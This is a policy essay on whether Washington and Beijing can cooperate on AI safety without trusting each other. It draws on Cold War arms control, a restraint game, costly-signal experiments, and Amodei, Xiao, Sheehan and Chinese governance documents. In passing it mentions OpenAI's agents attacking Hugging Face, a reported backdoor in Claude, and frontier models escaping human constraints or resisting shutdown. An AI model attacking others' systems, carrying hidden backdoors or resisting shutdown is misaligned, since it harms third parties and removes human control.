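During the Cold War, a group of American strategists worked out how to cooperate with an enemy they did not trust. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which supplied the most widely used definition of arms control. They wrote that the military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less on the competition and limiting the damage if war comes.

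Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains why Schelling and Halperin's argument was bold at the time, though some of it sounds obvious now. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain about some things, but Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two countries had strong reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where everyone assumed the conflict was sharpest. The equivalent claim today would be that Washington and Beijing should cooperate on frontier models because they compete over them, and not only on safer subjects such as schooling.

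Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, listed the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. Both wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, the number of false alarms and the risk that a third party would drag them into war. "This common interest does not depend on trust and good faith", he wrote. He suspected that pretending to trust each other would hinder them, since each side had to think clearly about what the other would do out of self-interest. Schelling thought that ancient rulers who hated each other, yet exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, might have understood the problem better than his contemporaries did.

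He also thought that restraint did not need a treaty. One side could hold back and make it known that it would keep doing so only if the other did something comparable. He pointed to the lines that patrolling bombers stayed behind, which apparently nobody had negotiated. Such limits had to be simple, because each side had to recognise them from the other's behaviour. He argued that a halt to all nuclear tests would last longer than a halt to some, since neither side would have to guess which tests the other still allowed itself.

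Schelling's chief example was the informal halt to nuclear testing then in force, which had begun in late 1958. He wondered whether it might last. This unwritten restraint between enemies survived for almost three years, longer than a sceptic might have expected, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. But the arrangement gave the United States no warning that it would end. Restraint on AI would also be harder to monitor. Radar can show a bomber crossing a line, but no comparable instrument shows one government that a company in the other country has started to train a dangerous model.

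Xiao Qian is the most prominent Chinese author to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 3), Xiao (2026) is frank about the distrust. Bessent had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and American officials were considering security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Yet Xiao also notes that a Chinese open-weight model helped Hugging Face contain the OpenAI breach without any agreement between the two governments.

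Xiao sorts the possible work by type of risk. Misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest early opportunity to cooperate. The governments could name categories of infrastructure that must not be targeted in AI-enabled attacks, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. A joint working group on malfunctions could compare methods for testing and for reporting incidents. Xiao expects the social effects of AI, such as harm to children and lost jobs, to be the least sensitive subject and so the easiest one for showing goodwill. As a first confidence-building measure, Xiao proposes emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which might later grow into a fuller crisis system. Three weeks after the article appeared, the governments agreed in principle to the incident channel.

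Although the article's title refers to safety despite distrust, Xiao expects progress to depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao had warned against moves like the American chip restrictions imposed just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because this serves its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange some of what they learn. American researchers know more about testing frontier models, while Chinese officials have several years' experience with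 legally required registration and testing of models. As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan suggests that a country should probably want its adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Sheehan's talks would still give each side information about the other. An American official cannot take a Chinese colleague's word that China is testing for some danger, but a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the colleague has thought about it seriously. Sheehan regards this as useful evidence, though not a guarantee, of what the other side might do. He differs most from Xiao over the political setting. Sheehan would leave the talks if Beijing offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that takes precautions as a favour will do so half-heartedly.

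In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the full text. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that the resulting progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the work deliberately.

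The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the people he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party's support. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter, although only about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the evening of July 28. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

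The letter supports the case for cooperation without trust because it calls for tools that would make a slowdown visible and ensure it applied to everyone. Its evidence is strongest on the danger and on the pressure inside American companies, and much weaker on whether Beijing would take part. Its request is addressed only to Washington.

### A game of restraint

A simple game shows what trust contributes to these arguments and what can replace it. Suppose each government must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back its most dangerous AI work or to race. Each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 because it has fallen behind, and its rival gets 3. The rival gets less than it would if both held back because racing still carries a risk of disaster.

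Let *p* be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to show restraint should therefore still race, even though joint restraint is the best outcome for both. Because each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, both can end up racing.

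| Version of the game | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Restraining alone costs less | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Racing alone pays more | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

Wheeler and the Birmingham programme try to raise *p*, while Schelling, Xiao and Sheehan try to change the points. If a government that restrains alone gets 1.5 instead of 0, restraint is worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and the required chance falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This is the argument for small steps, which a government can take even if it believes the other side will probably not follow. Checks that expose a racer early would also help, by cutting the reward for racing alone and the loss from restraining alone.

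A government that takes a step alone should lose little compared with what both gain if both take it. Making the step smaller does not ensure this. If a step has half the benefit, half the temptation and half the risk, the required chance is still 2/3, because all the differences have shrunk by the same proportion. A shared method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen meets the condition, since the country that offers it loses little if it gets nothing back. A two-week halt to all frontier training may not meet it, even though the halt is short, because a country could lose a good part of its lead if the other side carried on.

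If the payoff for racing alone is instead 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing, so trust cannot make restraint the better choice. Raising the payoff for restraining alone to 1.5 does not change this.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies and countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for a game with this third set of payoffs, because whoever slows down alone risks defeat. But that is also true of the basic game, in which two governments that trusted each other enough would both hold back. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if winning the race is better than stopping it together. People who expect the winner to gain lasting military superiority will believe that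 it is, while those who expect the winner to lose control of its own models will doubt it. Much of the disagreement about trust between Washington and Beijing is actually about how much winning is worth, which neither government can measure.

### What a costly signal proves

Each government might try to find out whether the other is trustworthy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows mathematically how costly signals can reveal this. These are actions that a trustworthy state would risk but an untrustworthy one would not. Restraint leaves both kinds of state open to exploitation, but an untrustworthy state also gives up what it could gain by exploiting its partner. A trustworthy state is therefore willing to take somewhat greater risks for mutual cooperation.

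Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them American undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer secretly assigned each player a benign or hostile type. Benign players earned the most from mutual cooperation, and hostile players earned the most from cheating a partner who cooperated. Each pair played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type.

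The payoffs show why a signal has to cost something. Cooperating in the first round cost a hostile player about 33 cents times that round's stakes, whatever the partner did. A hostile player who had fooled a benign partner could then cheat in the second round for an extra 67 cents times that round's stakes, or about 22 cents on average if only one partner in three was benign. Faking therefore stopped paying once the first round's stakes were more than two-thirds of the second's. Once they were more than twice the second's, even a benign player would not have risked cooperating. Between these limits, cooperation should have shown players whether their partner was benign or hostile.

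The players behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When the first round was nearly worthless, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of a player's type. When the first-round stakes were highest, their share was almost 85%, but few players cooperated. Benign pairs did best at middling stakes, but still far worse than is possible in theory. When players had been told that only a third of the others were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

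Students playing for a dollar don't represent governments well. But they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does, and Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The result suggests that costly signals help rivals, and that deep initial distrust is harder to overcome than Kydd's mathematics implies.

By this standard, nearly everything Washington and Beijing have exchanged on AI is weak evidence of sincerity, because a president loses nothing by saying that humans must stay in control. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, access to advanced chips, which it calls the most consequential and most easily verified test of sincerity in the AI talks. It also shows how a concession can fail to reassure. Around the May summit, Washington reportedly approved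 sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, on terms that gave the US government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing. An American official could regard the approvals as a real sacrifice of advantage, but according to the analysis, the terms could look to Beijing like a levy on China's computing industry and an opportunity to install backdoors.

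### The concessions of 1963

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for rivals who misread each other in this way. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of modest concessions and explains their purpose. It invites the rival to reciprocate without dictating how, and carries out the first concessions on schedule whether or not the rival does. Each concession must be verifiable, and none may weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions grow larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the first side responds in proportion and then resumes the concessions.

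The United States and the Soviet Union soon tried something similar. According to an anniversary essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book. On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The two governments agreed on June 20 to set up a hotline. On August 5, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October, Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

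The agreements came impressively fast, less than two years after the Soviet Union ended the earlier testing halt, so it is hard to argue that distrust makes agreement impossible. It is less clear that the gestures caused the agreements. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, so they needed further tests less than before. Kennedy's offer was conditional from the start, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests. Schelling could have cited the episode as proof that self-interest and a simple, visible limit are enough.

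By autumn the series of concessions had stalled. American allies, especially West Germany, worried about a deal made without them, and an election year was approaching. China, which was building its own bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud by the existing nuclear powers. The arms race continued. The two superpowers conducted most of their nuclear tests after the treaty, underground, and the Soviet missile force grew rapidly for the rest of the decade. The hotline remained in service, and the treaty ended American and Soviet fallout from atmospheric tests. So the concessions of 1963 removed some dangers that both sides disliked and left the competition in place. For AI, a comparable result would be a working incident channel and a shared refusal to release certain kinds of model, while both countries kept training stronger ones.

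### Concessions that a deceiver can afford

The main objection to small steps is that a government planning to race in secret can take them too. It can staff a hotline, send scientists to workshops and publish its tests for biological dangers, and it gains an advantage if these gestures persuade its rival to slow down. Yoder and Haynes report a stronger version of this objection from offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. They argue that any concession large enough to prove good intentions is too dangerous to make, and that smaller ones prove nothing.

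Kydd answers that there is usually something in between, and the experiment partly supports him. His answer also conflicts with the usual advice to start as small as possible. In the experiment, where one player in three was benign, a first step was informative only if its stakes were at least two-thirds of those of the main decision. The required fraction falls with initial trust, but a contact list or a joint seminar will hardly ever reach it.

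Schelling and Sheehan can reply that a useful step is still useful when a government takes it to deceive. If Beijing or Washington tests its models for the ability to design pathogens only to impress the other side, the tests still find dangerous models. Such steps are worth taking on their own merits, so they require no proof of good intentions. The deception does harm only if officials treat a long record of easy cooperation as evidence that the rival would also keep a promise that required sacrifice. Ten years of answered telephone calls, for example, would be little evidence that the other government had stopped training a forbidden model.

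Wheeler would add that even signals that require sacrifice need a receptive audience. In 1985 Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and continued testing. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, and many more people in the West believed him. The second offer was much harder to fake, but by then Western leaders had also spent three years meeting him and watching him change his country. Jervis thinks changes of that kind inside the Soviet Union did more for the success of arms control than the ingenuity of arms control theorists.

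The objection applies most strongly to what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want. A government risks little by trying hotlines and shared tests alone, so Washington and Beijing can begin them while expecting the worst of each other. A real slowdown in frontier training is a large concession, and years of small concessions would not make it much safer for one country to slow down alone. To do that, a government would need either much more confidence in its rival than it has now, or the tools that the signatories say do not yet exist.

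## The case against relying on the other side's word

Sceptics in both countries doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever trust each other enough for a joint slowdown. American sceptics suspect China of using safety talks to obtain advanced chips, while Chinese sceptics suspect the United States of using safety as an excuse to withhold them. A week before Xi's September visit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country saw the other as the problem.

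A government that finds these suspicions convincing might refuse all talks, refuse only the promises it cannot check, or move slowly. Few sceptics want to refuse all talks, and their arguments give little support for doing so.

### Sceptics who still want to talk

Just before the summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, set out what fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, expected from it. James Lewis thought Xi would try to "extract concessions from Trump at minimal cost", and said that none of China's past commitments had really come to fruition. Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best. His forecast was accurate, since the governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel within the week. Neither man suggested calling the summit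 off. Lewis saw it as a way to manage the rivalry and hoped it would go smoothly.

Other Americans want talks, but from a position of strength. In May, Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, Lawder reported. A lead may bring Beijing to talks, but when Chinese officials came to Geneva in May 2024, the session produced no agreement, even though the American lead was probably larger then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a Chinese company had only recently joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier.

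### Chips and safety in the same bargain

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. American sceptics fear that negotiators who want a success on AI will make concessions on chips and get only verbal assurances in return. The fear is reasonable, because the same two officials lead the talks on trade and on AI, and Washington reportedly approved some chip sales around the May summit. But Washington also tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, so the AI Dialogue has not prevented it from restricting chips. The risk is a good reason to give the AI negotiators no authority over chips, but not to stop them from meeting.

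The best evidence for the Chinese suspicion comes from an American plea for caution, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the essay, dated September 12, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, and predicted that his proposed restrictions would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) describes an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

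Three Chinese specialists gave more detailed criticism in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains from describing its product as decisive for civilisation, because governments then treat it as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps competitors out. Xiao Qian, who favours cooperation with Washington, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models.

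These critics represent Amodei's proposals accurately, and the connection they see between safety and containment also appears in non-Chinese analysis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by deciding who gets computing power. But a person can want to beat China and also fear runaway AI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, shares that fear and warned in May, in an essay summarised by aisafetychina, that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

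A fairer test of a safety proposal is whether the country making it gives anything up. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that American companies would fail this test. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", he said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). He was slightly wrong, because according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic now has a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Two weeks is a small sacrifice for a company whose best public model leads its closest open-weight Chinese competitor by about three months, so Chinese observers can reasonably wait for a larger one.

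Beijing is suspicious of American motives but has not refused talks. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase Amodei also uses for Anthropic's strategy.

### Hidden breaches and open reversals

American sceptics also worry that China's government could break a promise without anyone finding out. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and warns that compliance will be hard to verify. An American company that broke a commitment would have to fear reporters, courts, opposition politicians and its own employees, while in China the ruling party can silence all of them.

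The Soviet Union provides the strongest precedent. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a large programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government voiced its suspicions within a year, but the closed Soviet state kept up its denial, and no Russian leader acknowledged the military's role until 1992.

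A secret training run would leave even less evidence than an anthrax outbreak. But this is also true in the United States, where companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Amodei's first proposal is that every frontier company should let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, which he calls the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. The proposal implies that outsiders can't verify such commitments at American companies today. Openness still helps the public learn about accidents. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. Nobody can be confident that a similar accident at a Chinese company would become public as quickly.

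The danger of a hidden breach is therefore a strong reason to reject unverified promises about work inside laboratories. It matters much less for a promise not to release certain open-weight models, because anyone can see a release.

Chinese diplomats have long had a different complaint, that the United States openly breaks its promises after an election. In 2015 China, the United States and other powers concluded an agreement with Iran that limited its nuclear programme. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping within the limits. US policy on AI has changed just as abruptly. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If Biden's officials had promised China in Geneva that the US government would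 receive these results, the promise would have lasted eight months.

American policy can also change without an election. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that the Trump administration abruptly changed its chip export policy in its first year. In March 2025 no major technology company dared to propose that China should have leading American AI hardware, but by October the consensus against it was breaking down. That change favoured China, but it would still have taught Beijing not to rely on American rules staying the same. Another change may come soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and, according to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation.

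China can also change course without a change of leader, as it did when it cut off military channels in August 2022. The Chinese complaint is still valid, though limited, and is a reason for caution about the order of steps. Beijing should avoid giving up something permanent in return for an American policy that the next president can cancel, and prefer exchanges in which both sides benefit at once. It has no similar reason to avoid talks, since it would lose very little if an election cut them short.

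### How much safety a lead can buy

Many Americans think the best protection against a dangerous Chinese model is a better American one. Chhabra (2025), who led the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. Feith (2026), of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that he expected compute to be the decisive factor in the competition and that export controls were helping to keep Chinese chips behind. Quaggin (2026) reported that both parties supported keeping the American lead.

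Amodei gave ChinaTalk a more careful version of this argument. He said that if the two countries are level, nothing stops either of them from pushing on to the next stage, but a country that is ahead can wait while it tests its models. On this view, a government with a lead can use the extra time to work on safety without needing anything from its rival.

The American lead allows only a short delay. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace by half, while Chinese companies carry on at full speed. The Chinese companies draw level after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress in a year, so they have gained six months for safety work and used up their lead. They could spread the delay differently, but it would still total six months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make models safe. That is longer than even the highest published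 estimate of the lead, so he needs either a much longer lead or Chinese participation.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but to some extent it does. In July Anthropic complained that Chinese competitors were closing the gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies, and a six-month lead would last somewhat longer than six months.

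A lead also protects against only some of the dangers. It would help the United States if China tried to coerce the country with AI, but it would not have helped Hugging Face against OpenAI's agents. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead consists of, how long it has to last, and why anyone should assume that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest.

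Bauschard also wonders how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that the harder each country seeks security in technological superiority, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Keeping a lead is a strong reason not to slow down alone for long, but it is little reason to reject hotlines or shared tests, which would take away almost none of that lead.

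### Amodei's second essay on China

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, mostly concerns American legislation, but it also explains how Amodei would combine competition with coordination. He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He repeats his September proposal that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". In a footnote he applauds the White House for agreeing to the incident channel and encouraging further cooperation.

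The essay also answers the objection that American safety rules would help China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the answer and agrees with it. The answer is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh its fear of China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to keep that lead.

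Xiang's charge of contradiction is too simple. A country with a long lead loses less by restraining itself alone, so it can do so with less trust in its rival. For Washington, export controls and caution can therefore support each other. But the further behind China is, the more it would lose by holding back, and the more a joint slowdown would look like an agreement to stay behind. Amodei's plan makes it easier for the United States to slow down but gives China less reason to join in.

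According to Roytburg, Amodei told the UN Security Council on September 23 that countries should start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts, the last of these steps.

### Trump's refusal to add curbs at home

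The following morning, a few hours before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". He claimed that China wanted this too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The DOJ, or Department of Justice, prosecutes people after they have broken a law. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

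Xi's public remarks that day did not match Trump's description of China's position. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes Xi saying the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. But Xi did not propose a specific limit either, and the article also reports China's complaint that American export controls hold Chinese companies back.

Trump has allies in Congress and the press. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts. Even Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down too.

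A similar worry about international rules is that American companies would follow them because they face lawsuits and leaks, while Chinese companies would follow them only as long as the party wished. This is a serious objection to a moratorium, since a country that obeyed one alone would soon lose its lead, but it is a much weaker objection to rules on testing and disclosure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that American safety legislation would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If the United States starts with ten times China's compute, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. China also already requires companies to register and test their models, so testing rules would not obviously bind Americans more tightly.

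Five days after the summit, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So Trump objects more to legal limits than to precautions. His negotiators can therefore share test methods and warnings with Beijing, but they cannot trade a binding limit on American companies for a Chinese one. Emily Otto, another contributor to Lewis and colleagues, wants Washington to go first by forbidding American laboratories to fully automate their research and development. She thinks either country would frantically try to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction.

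### Rules that keep the follower behind

The last Chinese objection is that the leading country will write rules that preserve its lead. Cai Cuihong wants cooperation on AI risks, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Americans have given her some grounds for concern. In May Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". In a paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape its rules and norms.

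Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, fears the companies more than the government. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best AI and writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

Whether a treaty keeps the trailing country behind depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. If the treaty lets each country add 50% a year, the United States will have 22.5 units after two years and China 2.25, so the ratio stays at ten to one and the gap in units more than doubles. If the treaty instead caps each country at 12 units, China can eventually catch up. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would hurt China more, because the best ones are Chinese.

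Amodei's preferred rule is less one-sided than his Chinese critics might expect. He would block models that pass a threshold of dangerous ability until they have matching safeguards. The leading country would reach each threshold first, so the rule would bind it first and give the other time to catch up. But the rule requires tests for whether a model has passed the threshold, and Cai's objection would apply in full if only Americans designed them. That objection is an argument for designing the tests jointly, and it gives Beijing no reason to stay away.

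China made the same objection to the test ban treaty of 1963. It exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964 and kept testing for more than thirty years. In 1996, after 45 tests, it stopped and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will become more willing to accept limits as its models catch up. But Bessent wants to settle the rules while the United States is still ahead.

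## Whether Washington and Beijing mean the same by AI risk and responsibility

The two governments will first have to agree on what the rules are about. Even the word "safety" is a problem, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can therefore cover a model that escapes its operators' control, a stolen database and a rumour that officials fear will cause unrest. American officials usually leave these problems to different agencies, and the Trump administration treats rumours largely as a matter of free speech.

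The two countries' documents identify many of the same technical dangers of AI but assign responsibility differently. Chinese texts mostly describe what states owe one another and what companies owe the state, while the main American text describes what companies owe their own boards. None of these documents entitles either country to an explanation from the other when a model goes wrong.

### China's rules for states and companies

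Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. It calls on all governments to have AI systems tested according to their level of risk and to keep AI under human control, which few American officials would dispute. But much of it is about access to AI. It states that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that no country should hold others back through exclusive groups, technological monopolies or coercive measures.

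In the view behind China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a powerful state's main duty is to avoid obstructing others, and American chip controls breach that duty. The Initiative asks major countries to take special care only in military matters. It offers no remedy for a breach, though it supports discussing a new international AI body under the United Nations.

A Chinese standards committee published the more technical AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it as version 2.0 in September 2025. It sorts dangers into flaws in the technology, harmful uses and wider social effects. Version 2.0 adds a principle on preventing loss of control and also covers models that could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Framework assigns tasks to developers, service providers and users, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

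China also has binding rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) cites China's 2023 measures on generative AI services and its 2025 rules on labelling AI-made content. The 2023 measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent their models from producing material that incites people to overthrow the state. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. The company answers to the Chinese state, and the measures give a foreign victim no part in the process.

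In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses by attacking them (known as red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, though a company that does so risks embarrassment and perhaps official displeasure.

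### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published a starker warning than any in these documents. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to the essay, AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid self-improvement, and could even threaten human survival.

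Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

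The survival warning takes up half a sentence in a long essay, but it was evidently not a slip. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on November 27, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the editors were at least comfortable with it. This is weaker evidence of Beijing's views than a government regulation would be, but stronger than a professor's remark at a conference.

The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to set safety "red lines" but does not ask anyone to slow down. Since rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, the essay recommends building trust first through work on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster rescue. Joint work on flood warnings would be useful, but it would not show either government how the other handles a model that resists being shut down.

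Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries", clearly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that falling trust between major powers has delayed cooperation on joint risk assessment. So the essay treats the danger as common to all countries but holds the United States largely responsible for the failure to manage it.

Beijing had sounded quite different two months earlier. When American executives warned in September that AI might destroy humanity, China called this "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) in The Straits Times. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. The World Internet Conference's experts, most of them Chinese, have similar priorities. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing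 dangers today, but also want preparations for existential ones.

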